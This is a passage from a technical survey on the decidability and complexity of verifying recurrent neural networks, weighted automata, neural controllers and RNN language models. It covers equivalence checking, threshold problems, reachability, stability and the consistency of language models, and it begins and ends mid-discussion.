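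For two layers with 1,000 coordinates each, the bound is 2,001 letters. Trying every word within that bound would mean checking about 2^2001 words for a two-letter alphabet, and textbook algorithms from the early 1970s took exponential time. Kiefer traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, from which one could have derived a polynomial-time algorithm, and credits Wen-Guey Tzeng with the first explicit one, in 1992. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) adds a randomised procedure that can run very quickly on parallel computers and also returns a word on which the automata differ.

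The length bound is close to the best possible. A layer can move a 1 through n coordinates, one coordinate per letter, and output the last coordinate. Its output is 0 on every word with fewer than n − 1 letters, so testing only these words cannot distinguish it from a layer that always outputs 0.

Kiefer's minimisation algorithm uses the same method to find the smallest WFA that computes a given function, also in polynomial time. In the example, it would replace the separate counts p and q with their difference.

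Stacking several layers makes no difference if they are all time-invariant and have no ReLU between them, because their joint state still changes linearly. A ReLU in the recurrence of just one of the two models is enough to make equivalence undecidable. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU RNN and a given probabilistic automaton assign the same probabilities, even if the automaton is deterministic.

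### Can a linear output reach a threshold?

Suppose a model accepts a word if its linear output is at least some number θ. The polynomial-time algorithm does not tell us whether two such models accept the same words, because it compares their outputs as numbers and not the answers they lead to. If one of the models rejects everything, that question is just satisfiability for the other. For a single layer with a linear output, satisfiability depends on the gate:

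| Gate | Does some word reach the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Constant and diagonal, with rational entries | Decidable |
| Constant, any rational matrix | Open, and at least as hard as Skolem's problem |
| Diagonal, depends on the input | Undecidable |
| Any matrix, depends on the input | Undecidable |

The last row comes from probabilistic automata, which are WFAs whose weights are probabilities. Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that the threshold problem is undecidable for them. Vincent Blondel and Vincent Canterini later showed that it remains undecidable with 46 states and a two-letter alphabet, and Bell (2019), in *Polynomially Ambiguous Probabilistic Automata on Restricted Languages*, reports a further reduction to 25 states. A linear layer with 25 coordinates is therefore enough for undecidability. Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of RWKV-7 or DeltaNet can compute the output of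 any WFA with rational weights. So in exact arithmetic no algorithm can decide, for all such models, whether the output is ever positive.

Linear algebra settles equivalence because a linear equation that holds for a few vectors holds for all their linear combinations. Inequalities don't have this property. If vectors u and v both satisfy h ≤ 1, the combination 2u − v may not.

**Constant gates.** If the gate never changes, each letter contributes to the final output independently of the others. A letter k places before the end contributes its increment multiplied k times by the gate. Choosing the best letter for each place separately therefore maximizes the output.

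For example, let the gate be −1/2, with increment +1 for a and −1 for b. To maximize the output, the letters should alternate, ending in a. The output is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, so the word ababa reaches 1.9375, but no word reaches 2. If the gate is diagonal with rational entries, then far enough from the end of the word, the best letter depends only on the largest diagonal entry, in absolute value, that affects the output. The best letters there repeat with period one or two, so an algorithm can find a formula for the best total at each length and compare it with θ.

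This fails for other constant matrices, because they can rotate the state and the best letters may never settle into a pattern. Even with a one-letter alphabet, deciding whether the output reaches a threshold is then at least as hard as Skolem's problem, which asks whether a given linear recurrence ever produces 0. The outputs on a, aa, aaa and so on can follow any linear recurrence, such as u_n = 2u_{n−1} − 3u_{n−2}. The numbers −u_n² also follow a linear recurrence, and they reach the threshold 0 exactly when some u_n is 0. According to *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (Bell and Semukhin, 2021), Skolem's problem is known to be decidable only for recurrences that look back at most four terms.

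**Diagonal gates that depend on the input.** Researchers have looked for decidable cases of the threshold problem by limiting an automaton's ambiguity, the number of routes with non-zero weight by which it can accept a word. Earlier work had shown that the problem is decidable if the number of routes has a fixed bound across all words. Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018) show in *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* that it is undecidable if the number may grow linearly with the length of the word. With a one-letter alphabet, the problem is decidable even if the number grows polynomially, and Bell and Semukhin give an exponential-time algorithm for this case.

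A diagonal layer falls just on the undecidable side of the border for larger alphabets. In the corresponding WFA, a route stays in the extra state that always holds 1, moves to one coordinate when a letter adds its increment there, and never leaves that coordinate. A word of n letters has at most n such routes for each coordinate, plus those that start from the initial state. The automata in the proof by Daviaud and colleagues pass through several states in turn, which a diagonal layer cannot do, so their theorem does not cover diagonal layers.

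The following argument, which is not in their paper, does. It uses Minsky machines again, but the word now lists the steps of the run in reverse order. Recall the letters u (add 1), d (subtract 1) and e (find that the counter is zero). Give the layer three coordinates:

| Coordinate | On u | On d | On e |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | double | halve | add 1 |
| m | halve | double | add 1 |
| k | keep | keep | add 1 |

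Let the output be 2k − p − m. The run ude, in which the counter is zero at the test, becomes the word edu. Over this word, p takes the values 1, 1/2, 1 and m takes 1, 2, 1, so the output is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The false run ue becomes eu, which leaves p = 2 and m = 1/2, so the output is 2 − 2 − 1/2 = −1/2.

In general, each e adds 1 to p. The letters after that e, which are the earlier steps of the run, turn the 1 into 2^c, where c is the counter's value at the time of the test. The test contributes 2 − 2^c − 2^(−c) to the output. This contribution is 0 if c = 0 and at most −1/2 if c is any other integer.

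The same device checks everything else. The machine is in a given state if it has entered that state once more often than it has left it, counting the start as an entry, so checking the order of the states also means testing whether certain counts are zero. Before a subtraction, the program has to verify that the counter is positive. It moves the counter's value to a spare counter, one unit at a time, until a test finds zero, and then moves it back. A negative value would get further from zero, so the test would never succeed. With suitable starting values, the coordinates also check that the run ends in the final state. The output is then 0 on a halting run and at most −1/2 on every other word, so an algorithm for the threshold 0 would solve the halting problem.

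A rough estimate of the highest output would be enough to solve the problem, because of the gap between 0 and −1/2. Daviaud and colleagues prove that a version of the threshold problem with such a gap is decidable for probabilistic automata with polynomially many routes. Their algorithm ignores routes with many random choices because the total probability of those routes is tiny, but a layer that may double a coordinate leaves no such small remainder to ignore.

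Making letter order irrelevant does not help in general either. Bell proves that the threshold problem is undecidable for probabilistic automata with commuting matrices, where a word's probability depends only on how often each letter occurs. The letter counts then serve as the unknowns in a polynomial equation, as in Hilbert's tenth problem.

### One layer with a ReLU output

If the output may use ReLU, two coordinates are enough for undecidability. The proof is another reduction from Post's correspondence problem, the tile-matching problem used earlier for probabilistic automata. None of the papers discussed here contains this version of the argument, but it is short enough to check by hand.

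The alphabet has one letter for each tile. For a string of bits w, let enc(w) be the number that represents w in Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks, with the base-4 digits 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. On the tile with u on top and v below, the layer computes

h1 → 4^(−|u|) h1 + enc(u)

h2 → 4^(−|v|) h2 + enc(v)

where |u| is the number of bits in u. Multiplying by 4^(−|u|) moves the old digits to the right, and adding enc(u) fills the free places in front. The coordinate h1 therefore stores the whole top row and h2 the whole bottom row, with each new tile placed to the left of the earlier ones. The gate is diagonal and depends on the input.

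Take the tile (11, 1) followed by the tile (0, 01):

| After the tile | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 1) | 15/16, for the string 11 | 3/4, for the string 1 |
| (0, 01) | 15/64 + 1/4 = 31/64, for 011 | 3/64 + 7/16 = 31/64, for 011 |

The rows match. To detect this, let the model output

1 − ReLU(h1 − h2) − ReLU(h2 − h1)

which is 1 minus the distance between h1 and h2. Different strings have different numbers, so the output is 1 if the rows match and less than 1 otherwise. The model accepts some word if and only if the tiles have a solution, so satisfiability is undecidable. Bell notes that Post's problem is already undecidable with five tiles, which means that a model with one layer, two coordinates and a five-letter alphabet is enough. Alsmann and Lange use three layers and a hidden state that grows with the Minsky machine, but their gates are constant.

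The ReLUs are needed only if the model accepts by a threshold. They make a match give the highest possible output, 1, so it is enough to check whether some word's output reaches 1. If the model instead accepts when its output is exactly 1, the linear output 1 + h1 − h2 works equally well.

### Models that forget

In many recurrent models, early input affects the state less and less over time, which can make verification easy. For example, the state of the memory layer h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t lies between 0 and 4/3 if the inputs are 0 and 1. If two words end in the same two symbols, the states before those symbols differ by at most 4/3, and each shared symbol divides the difference by 4. The final states therefore differ by at most 1/12.

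Suppose the output changes no faster than the state and, on every word, is at least 0.1 away from the threshold (a margin of 0.1). An accepted word and a rejected word then have outputs at least 0.2 apart, so two words that end in the same two symbols are either both accepted or both rejected. Testing 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11 is therefore enough to determine whether the model accepts anything. Equivalence with another such model, or any rule given by a finite automaton, is just as easy to check, because the model is itself a finite automaton that stores the last two symbols.

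Barbara Hammer and Peter Tiňo proved in 2003 that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate a non-linear RNN as closely as one likes, on inputs of any length, if the RNN's weights are small enough for every step to bring different states closer together.

The number of symbols that matter depends strongly on the gate. If the gate is 0.99 instead of 1/4, the state can range from 0 to 100, and the difference falls below 0.2 only after 619 shared symbols. The problem is still decidable, but no computer could try all 2^619 endings.

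An algorithm can decide the question without knowing the margin in advance, provided there is one. For k = 1, 2, 3, ..., it computes a range for the output after each possible ending of k symbols, and stops when each range lies entirely on one side of the threshold. It then has the answer for all words. This must happen for some k if there is a margin; otherwise the algorithm may run forever.

The tile model shows that this can happen. If every tile has at least one bit on top and one below, all the model's gates are at most 1/4, so it forgets at least as fast as the model above. Suppose the first tile is (1, 0) and all later ones are (0, 0). The rows never match, because they differ in the bit from the first tile, but each later tile divides the distance between h1 and h2 by 4. After ten (0, 0) tiles, the output is 1 − 1/2,097,152, whereas the same ten tiles without the first give exactly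 1. The answer depends on the first tile however many follow it, so no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to determine it.

Forgetting and a margin make satisfiability decidable only when they occur together. The layer with the coordinates p, m and k has a margin, since its output is either 0 or at most −1/2, but it does not forget, because doubling lets an early letter count as much as a late one. Multiplying all its gates by 1/4 gives gates of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the layer forgets. Its output is still 0 on halting runs and negative on all other words, but each letter after a false test now divides the penalty by 4, so the layer no longer has a margin. Satisfiability is undecidable for both versions.

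A margin can also help models whose memory of early inputs never fades, as long as they don't magnify differences. Michael Rabin, who introduced probabilistic automata in 1963, proved that if an automaton's acceptance probabilities all stay at least some fixed distance from the threshold, the words it accepts form a regular language. A step of the automaton never moves two probability distributions further apart, so two prefixes that lead to almost the same distribution get the same answer after any continuation. All prefixes therefore fall into finitely many groups. If the distance is known, it limits the number of groups and therefore the length of the shortest accepted word. However, Bell and Semukhin cite a proof that it is undecidable whether such a distance exists, even for automata with 420 states and two letters.

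### Counters

A model that counts letters must give the first a in a long word as much weight as the last. The simplest case is an SSM in which every gate is 1. The state of one such layer depends only on how often each letter occurs, so satisfiability is the question of whether some combination of counts makes the ReLU output equal to 1. After guessing the last letter and which ReLUs are zero, one has to decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution, which is in NP. The models that Alsmann and Lange build from 0-1 integer programs have this form and accept no long words anyway, so the problem is also NP-hard and therefore NP-complete.

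One more layer makes the problem undecidable, even if all gates are still 1. Let the first layer store the two counters of a Minsky machine and, for each state, the number of times the run has entered that state minus the number of times it has left. At each position, the ReLU network φ can then check whether the step was allowed, and the second layer adds up the errors. In the false run uudde from the earlier example, the machine has left its start state once when the second u arrives, so the count for that state is 0 where it should be 1. These counts replace the separate layer that Alsmann and Lange need to remember the previous state.

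The two cases differ in when the model can test its counters. With one layer, it can test them only at the end of the input, and the number of counters hardly matters. A second layer can use the results of tests at every position.

Non-linear RNNs can also let the result of a test affect the next step. The usual theoretical model is the real-time counter automaton, a finite automaton with a fixed number of whole-number counters that takes one step per letter. Each step may depend on the letter, the automaton's state and which counters are zero. William Merrill proved in 2020 that the languages of these automata are closed under intersection and complement. Checking such an automaton against a rule that another one can express therefore again reduces to satisfiability.

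With one counter, satisfiability is decidable. Suppose an automaton has n states and accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state with its counter at zero. Suppose also that the counter rises above n² on a shortest accepted word. Each height from 1 to the peak has a pair of states: the automaton's state when the counter was last at that height before the peak, and its state when the counter first returned to that height afterwards. There are only n² possible pairs, so two heights have the same pair. Because the states match, we can remove the part of the word that climbs from the lower of these heights to the higher one, and the part that comes back down, and the automaton will still accept. This contradicts the choice of a shortest word, so the counter never has to exceed n². For an automaton with 10 states, this leaves 10 × 101 = 1,010 combinations of state and count to search.

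The argument fails with two counters, because cutting out a rise and the matching fall of one counter may change the other. Two counters are enough to simulate a Minsky machine, one step per input letter, and halting is undecidable for Minsky machines, so no other argument can replace it.

Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs can count. An LSTM updates each of its memory cells by the rule

c_t = f c_{t−1} + i g

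where f and i lie between 0 and 1, g lies between −1 and 1, and all three depend on the input and on the network's previous output. If f and i are 1 and g is 1 or −1, the cell goes up or down by 1. The functions that produce these values come as close to 1 as one likes but reach it only after rounding, so exact counting is an idealisation. The network can also test a counter, because its output includes tanh(c): tanh(0) is 0, while for any other whole number the result is at least 0.76 in size. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) lacks this ability. Each new value in a GRU is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range.

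A number that stays in a fixed range can still store a count if it has enough digits, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's first construction, where the count is the number of ones after the binary point. Either the number's size or its number of digits has to grow with the input. To recognise the words with as many a's as b's, a model must be in a different state for each number of a's it has read, because adding n b's completes a correct word only after exactly n a's. Counting up to n a's therefore takes n + 1 different states, which need at least log₂(n + 1) bits to store. A model with 20 bits of state in total can count at most 1,048,575 a's, whatever its architecture.

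## What changes when the inputs or starting states are real numbers?

Every search so far has relied on listing the words over a finite alphabet, but no program can list all possible real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings.

A network that controls a car receives the car's state at each step and chooses an action, which changes the state. If one function N describes both the network and the car's response, the states follow x_{k+1} = N(x_k). Engineers do not know the starting state exactly, so they specify a box that contains it, such as a speed between 29 and 31 metres per second and a gap to the next car between 50 and 52 metres. The system is unsafe if any starting state in the box ever leads to a bad region, such as a gap of zero. Checking robustness is the same problem limited to a single step.

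### Following a box through the network

Take a network with one coordinate and two ReLU units:

N(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1/2 it doubles x, and between 1/2 and 1 its value falls back from 1 to 0. Suppose the starting box is the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, and the bad region is everything from 0.95 to 1. As long as the second ReLU stays at zero, each step doubles the value, so three steps give 8x. This leads to the bad region if

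0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, 4x ≤ 0.5 and 8x ≥ 0.95

Any x from 0.11875 to 0.125 satisfies these conditions. For example, 0.12 leads to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.96.

The same method works for every ReLU network. Once we fix which ReLUs are zero at each step, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the question becomes a list of linear inequalities, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If the inequalities have a solution, they have a rational one with polynomially many digits. However, the number of patterns of zero ReLUs to try can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the example, the graph has 2^k straight pieces after k steps.

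A solution can still be checked in polynomial time, so reachability is in NP if the limit on the number of steps is written in unary. Without a limit, the problem is semi-decidable, because checking runs of one step, then two, and so on will eventually find any unsafe run.

### Four units per layer are enough

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues ask whether verification becomes easier for narrow networks. The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. The number of layers can be large. For ReLU networks of width 4, the complexity is:

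| Limit on the number of steps | From one known starting point | From anywhere in a box |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | EXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The right-hand column states their theorem, and the middle column follows from the same construction. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time without being given a proposed solution to check. An algorithm only has to run the network if the starting point is known, but if the starting point can be anywhere in a box, it also has to find the right one.

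The proof uses three coordinates to simulate a Turing machine exactly, and it encodes the tape with Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 digits 1 and 3. The coordinate x_1 holds the tape to the left of the machine's current cell, x_2 holds the machine's state followed by the rest of the tape, and x_3 is working space. The starting box fixes the machine's state but not its tape, and the target region contains the points where the machine has accepted. Some point of the box should then reach the target exactly when the machine accepts some input.

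But almost no point in the box encodes a tape. Only half of the numbers from 0 to 1 have a valid first digit, and each further digit halves what remains, so less than a millionth is left after 20 digits. A simulation that starts from an invalid point is meaningless and could end in the target region even if the machine accepts nothing.

No network can repair this by first mapping every point of the box to a valid encoding. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so a network that produced two different encodings would also produce every number between them, including invalid ones that lie in a gap. A network whose outputs are all valid encodings must therefore map every point to the same one.

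Bournez and colleagues detect invalid points instead, with the fourth coordinate. Before each step, the network computes err(4x_1), where

err(y) = ReLU(1 − y) + ReLU(1/2 − |y − 5/2|)

For y between 0 and 4, this is zero exactly when y is from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4, that is, when the leading digit of x_1 is valid. The network checks x_2 in a similar way. It then sets x_4 to the larger of its old value and the new error, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). x_4 starts at 0 and never decreases, so it stays positive after the first error. The target region requires x_4 = 0.

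Here are three possible starting values of x_1, the first two from Bournez and colleagues:

| x_1 | In base 4 | Effect on x_4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.111… | None, because every digit is valid |
| 1/8 | 0.02 | Rises to 1/2 at once, because 4x_1 = 1/2 |
| 89/256 | 0.1121 | Rises to 1/4 when the machine has moved far enough left to bring the digit 2 to the front |

If the machine never goes that far left, the network never flags 89/256. This is harmless because the machine would run the same way with a valid digit in that place.

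The network has to check the digits one at a time, because the set of valid encodings has infinitely many gaps and the points where a ReLU network outputs zero form only finitely many flat-sided pieces. The simulation already shifts the tape to bring each digit to the front before the machine reads it, so the network can check the digit then.

The simulation must be exact, because each shift that exposes a new digit multiplies the coordinate, and any error in it, by 4. After k such shifts, an error of ε grows to about 4^k ε, so an error of one in a million exceeds 1 after ten shifts. A fixed network has a fixed accuracy, so an approximate simulation cannot last for exponentially many steps, let alone an unlimited number. The theorem also depends on exact arithmetic, because rounding errors would grow in the same way.

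Without a step limit, reachability is already undecidable at width 3, because the proof can use one exact starting point and doesn't need the fourth coordinate. That coordinate, the flag, matters when the algorithm has to search a whole box of starting points.

### Narrower networks

The companion paper by Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, considers networks that run only once but can have many layers. The input is one real number from 0 to 1, and the question is whether some input gives the output 0. The paper also considers an easier setting for hardness proofs, in which only valid encodings of a given length count as inputs:

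| Width | Only valid encodings as inputs | Any number from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Width 1 is easy because each layer has only one ReLU. The output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, and each layer adds at most one bend to its graph, so an algorithm can check every piece. With two units per layer, the number of pieces can double at each step, as in the example above.

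The hardness proof is a reduction from 3SAT. The input stores the value of each variable as a digit, 1 for true and 3 for false. For each clause, the network divides its error value by 4 and adds 3/4. It then reads the digits in turn, moving each to the end of the number after use, and subtracts the 3/4 if some digit makes the clause true. After the last digit, the input is back in its original order, ready for the next clause.

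For the clauses "X1 or not X2" and "not X1 or X2", setting X1 to true and X2 to false gives the input 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. The network outputs 3/4 because the second clause is false. If both variables are true, the input is 5/16 and the output is 0.

This takes three units per layer. To cover all real numbers from 0 to 1, Bournez and colleagues add a small network of width 2, applied once per digit. Its result is zero only when the number is very close to one of the 2^n valid encodings of n variables. A fourth unit carries this result through the rest of the computation.

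All these constructions bring later digits to the front by magnifying small differences. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that reachability is easier for networks that never move two points further apart. Some architectures enforce this property.

One simple case is when each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed number below 1, so that every trajectory approaches the same point. If that point is inside the bad region, the system is unsafe. If it is some distance away from the region, we can calculate a number of steps after which no trajectory can enter the region, so only finitely many steps need checking. This argument does not cover limits exactly on the region's boundary or networks that preserve some distances, such as those that rotate the state.

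### Sigmoid and tanh

Networks with smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh do not divide into linear pieces. Even if such a network runs only once, nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable in general. The sigmoid function is

sigmoid(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1)

so y = sigmoid(x) means that (e^x + 1) y = e^x. With this translation, a verification question asks whether some real numbers satisfy equations and inequalities that use addition, multiplication and e^x. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether an algorithm can still do so when the statements may also contain e^x is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, and it has been open since the 1950s.

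Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this problem is equivalent to verification for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). If either problem is decidable, so is the other.

The translation above gives one direction. For the other, a verification question has to express multiplication and exponentials, although a network only adds, multiplies by constants and applies its four functions. Isac and colleagues do this through logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

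sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

At x = 1/2, this equals 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). We can write an inverse such as sigmoid⁻¹(x) into the question by asking for a number a with sigmoid(a) = x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(uv) = ln u + ln v, and y = e^x is the same as x = ln y.

This direction of the proof needs NLReLU. For networks that use only the more common activation functions, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would still give a verification algorithm, but the converse is unproven, so verification could be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Isac and colleagues note that earlier work had found an algorithm for sigmoid and tanh networks with a single hidden layer.

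### Verification with a tolerance

A computer can calculate the output of a sigmoid network to as many digits as necessary. This settles whether the output on a given input is above or below 0.9, unless it is exactly 0.9. To avoid such borderline cases, one can allow a tolerance δ. A correct algorithm must then follow these rules:

- It answers yes if some input in the box gives an output within δ of the bad region.
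- It answers no if every output is more than 2δ away from the bad region.
- In all other cases, it may give either answer.

Suppose outputs of 0.9 or more are bad, and δ = 0.01. If the highest possible output is 0.895, the algorithm must answer yes. If it is 0.87, the algorithm must answer no. If it is 0.885, either answer is acceptable. A no therefore proves that the network is safe, with a margin of at least δ. A yes can be a false alarm, because it only means that some output comes within 2δ of the bad region.

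Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for networks of width 6, both for a single run and for repeated runs with a step limit written in unary. The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activation functions, such as GELU and Swish. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks of any width, so the new result shows that it remains NP-complete even when the network is narrow.

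The proof replaces each ReLU in a width-4 network with smooth units. In each layer, four units pass on the current values almost unchanged, and the other two approximate the ReLU. A tanh unit, for example, can pass on a value x because tanh(hx)/h is close to x when h is small. At h = 0.01 and x = 1, it is 0.99997.

Approximation works here because the number of steps is bounded. If errors grow like 4^k, then k steps need about 2k extra bits of precision, which is polynomial in the input length when k is given in unary. If k is given in binary, the number of bits is exponential in the input length, and whether the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard remains open.

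When there is no step limit, allowing a tolerance does not make the problem decidable. Bournez and colleagues show that in this case no algorithm can approximate the worst output for ReLU networks of width 4 to within any fixed error below 1/4.

### Neural networks that control physical systems

In control theory, the system under control is called the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe the network N and the plant P separately:

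u_k = N(x_{k-1})

x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k)

The network computes a control signal u_k from the current state, and the plant's next state depends on both. Researchers already knew that reachability is undecidable for some complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that, with a network as the controller, reachability is undecidable even for a simple plant that only copies the control signal, so that x_k = u_k.

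Their network simulates a Minsky machine whose program has numbered lines. The state consists of the current line number p and the two counters. For each line n, the network computes

s = ReLU(ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − n))

This is the counter model D's test for zero, applied to p − n, so s is 1 on line n and 0 on every other line. The instruction on line n can then change a counter c and the line number p as follows:

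| Instruction on line n | New c | New p |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | c + s | p + s |
| Subtract 1 | ReLU(c − s) | p + s |
| Go to line m if c = 0 | c | p + s + (m − n − 1) ReLU(s − c) |

If the machine is on line n and c = 0, the last row gives n + 1 + m − n − 1 = m, so the machine moves to line m. If c is positive, ReLU(s − c) is 0 and the machine moves to line n + 1. The network computes all the instructions in parallel, and instructions on other lines change nothing because their s is 0.

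The problem is undecidable even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, with (0, 0, 0) as the only starting state. It also stays undecidable with one hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs can grow. The one-hidden-layer network performs one layer of the original network at each step, and a 1 cycles through an extra set of coordinates to mark every seventh step, when a full pass through the original layers is complete.

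This network stores its memory in counters that can grow without limit, while the width-4 networks store theirs in long strings of digits. Its states are therefore unbounded, so this proof does not apply to a physical system that keeps its state within fixed limits, but the width-4 result does.

Reachability is at least semi-decidable for some useful plants, such as those that switch between finitely many linear rules depending on which region the state is in. Schilling and Zimmermann say such rules can describe adaptive cruise control. They represent the network, the plant, the starting states and the target with finite automata that read real numbers as infinite binary strings. An algorithm can combine these automata to check, for any given number of steps, whether some starting state reaches the target.

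### Does the system settle down from every starting state?

A controller often has to bring a system to rest wherever it starts. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study this question for one of the simplest kinds of recurrent network:

x_{t+1} = sat(A x_t)

Here A is a matrix of rational numbers, and sat replaces entries above 1 with 1 and entries below −1 with −1. The system has no inputs or added constants. Without sat, every trajectory approaches 0 exactly when all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value, which is easy to check.

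Saturation can change whether a system reaches 0. Let A have rows (2, −1) and (4, −2). Then A² = 0, so without sat every starting point reaches 0 within two steps. For example, (1, 1) goes to (1, 2) and then to (0, 0). With sat, (1, 2) is clipped to (1, 1), so the system stays at (1, 1).

Blondel and colleagues prove Sontag's conjecture that no algorithm can decide whether every trajectory approaches 0. The problem is undecidable even if some power of A is zero, as in the example.

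Blondel and colleagues base the proof on Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible combination of state and tape contents. The ordinary halting problem is unsuitable because it concerns only one starting configuration, while stability concerns all of them.

Their system simulates the machine and uses one coordinate, z, as a switch. While z is 1, the simulation runs, and z also supplies the constants that the formula lacks. If the machine halts or an invalid leading digit appears, z falls to 0 within finitely many steps and sets all the other coordinates to 0. The same happens if z starts strictly between −1 and 1, while starting at −1 gives a mirror image of the simulation. So some trajectory never reaches the origin exactly when the machine can run forever from some configuration.

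Here an algorithm can confirm good behaviour but not always bad behaviour, the reverse of reachability. To confirm stability, it first checks the eigenvalues of A, then repeatedly applies the update to the cube of all states with entries from −1 to 1 until the image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on, sat has no effect, and the eigenvalues guarantee that every trajectory approaches 0.

No similar search finds all the unstable systems. Searching for repeating trajectories would miss some, because Blondel and colleagues show that some unstable systems have no repeating trajectory except the one that stays at 0. There is also no computable limit on how many steps a stable system can take to reach 0. For infinitely many n, some system with n coordinates reaches 0 from every starting point but needs more than 2^n steps from at least one of them, and the same is true with any other computable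 function in place of 2^n. Without saturation, a system that always reaches 0 does so in at most n steps.

Stability is decidable if A is symmetric, meaning that the influence of coordinate i on coordinate j is the same as that of j on i. It is then enough to check that every eigenvalue has absolute value less than 1. If so, A shortens every non-zero vector by at least a fixed proportion, and sat never lengthens a vector, so every trajectory approaches 0.

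## Which questions about a language model's probabilities can be decided?

The models considered so far read a whole word and then accept or reject it. A language model instead gives a probability for each possible next symbol after every prefix. It first computes a number, called a logit, for each symbol in its alphabet Σ and for a special stop symbol. The symbols in Σ are usually called tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the probability of the stop symbol at the end.

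To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, feeds it back into the model as the next input, and repeats until it draws the stop symbol. In the simplest example, a is the only token besides the stop symbol, and both logits are always 0. The model then stops with probability 1/2 at every step, and the string of n a's has probability 2^−(n+1).

### Models that may never stop

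A language model is consistent, or tight, if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. In the example they do, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If they add up to less than 1, the difference is the probability that the model generates tokens forever.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of an inconsistent RNN. Its one ReLU unit counts the a's so far. The logit for a is this count t, and the stop logit is always 0, so the stopping probability is 1/(e^t + 1), which gives 0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 and so on. The model can stop at any step, but its chance of stopping shrinks too fast for it to be certain to stop eventually. The chance that it is still running falls to 0.5, 0.366, 0.322 and 0.307, then levels off near 0.298, so finite strings have a total probability of about 0.702.

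A model can still be consistent if its stopping probability shrinks more slowly. If the probability is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the chance of still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0, so the model is consistent, although its strings have infinite average length. In general, a model is consistent exactly when its stopping probabilities add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. With more than one token, the stopping probability at step t is an average over all prefixes of that length, weighted by their probabilities, so computing it can take a very long time.

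Training does not guarantee consistency. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer RNN trained on the single string a. Its stopping probability is 1/2 for the first two steps, the only ones that matter for this string, and then shrinks quickly. The gradient is zero, so training leaves the model unchanged, even though it runs forever with probability about 0.15. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this can happen with one layer. They also point out that comparing two models by perplexity, a standard score based on the probabilities the models give to real text, is unfair unless we know how much probability each assigns to finite strings.

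### A hidden program decides when the model stops

No algorithm can decide whether a ReLU RNN language model is consistent. To prove this, Chen and colleagues add three units to their RNN that simulates a Turing machine, in which a signal is 1 only at the step T when the machine halts:

- A clock equals t + 1 after t letters.
- A switch changes from 0 to 1 just after the signal and stays at 1.
- A ramp starts at 0 and grows by 3 per step once the switch is on.

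The logit for `a` equals the clock, and the stop logit equals the ramp minus the clock. If the machine never halts, the ramp stays at 0 and the stopping probability is 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))). This probability is 0.119 at t = 0 and shrinks so fast that all finite strings have a total probability of about 0.14.

If the machine halts, the stop logit eventually gains 1 per step on the logit for a. The two are equal after 3T + 5 letters, and from then on the stopping probability approaches 1, so the model is consistent. For T = 2, some of the values are:

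| Letters so far | Stop logit minus logit for a | Stopping probability | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 3 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.257 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.188 |

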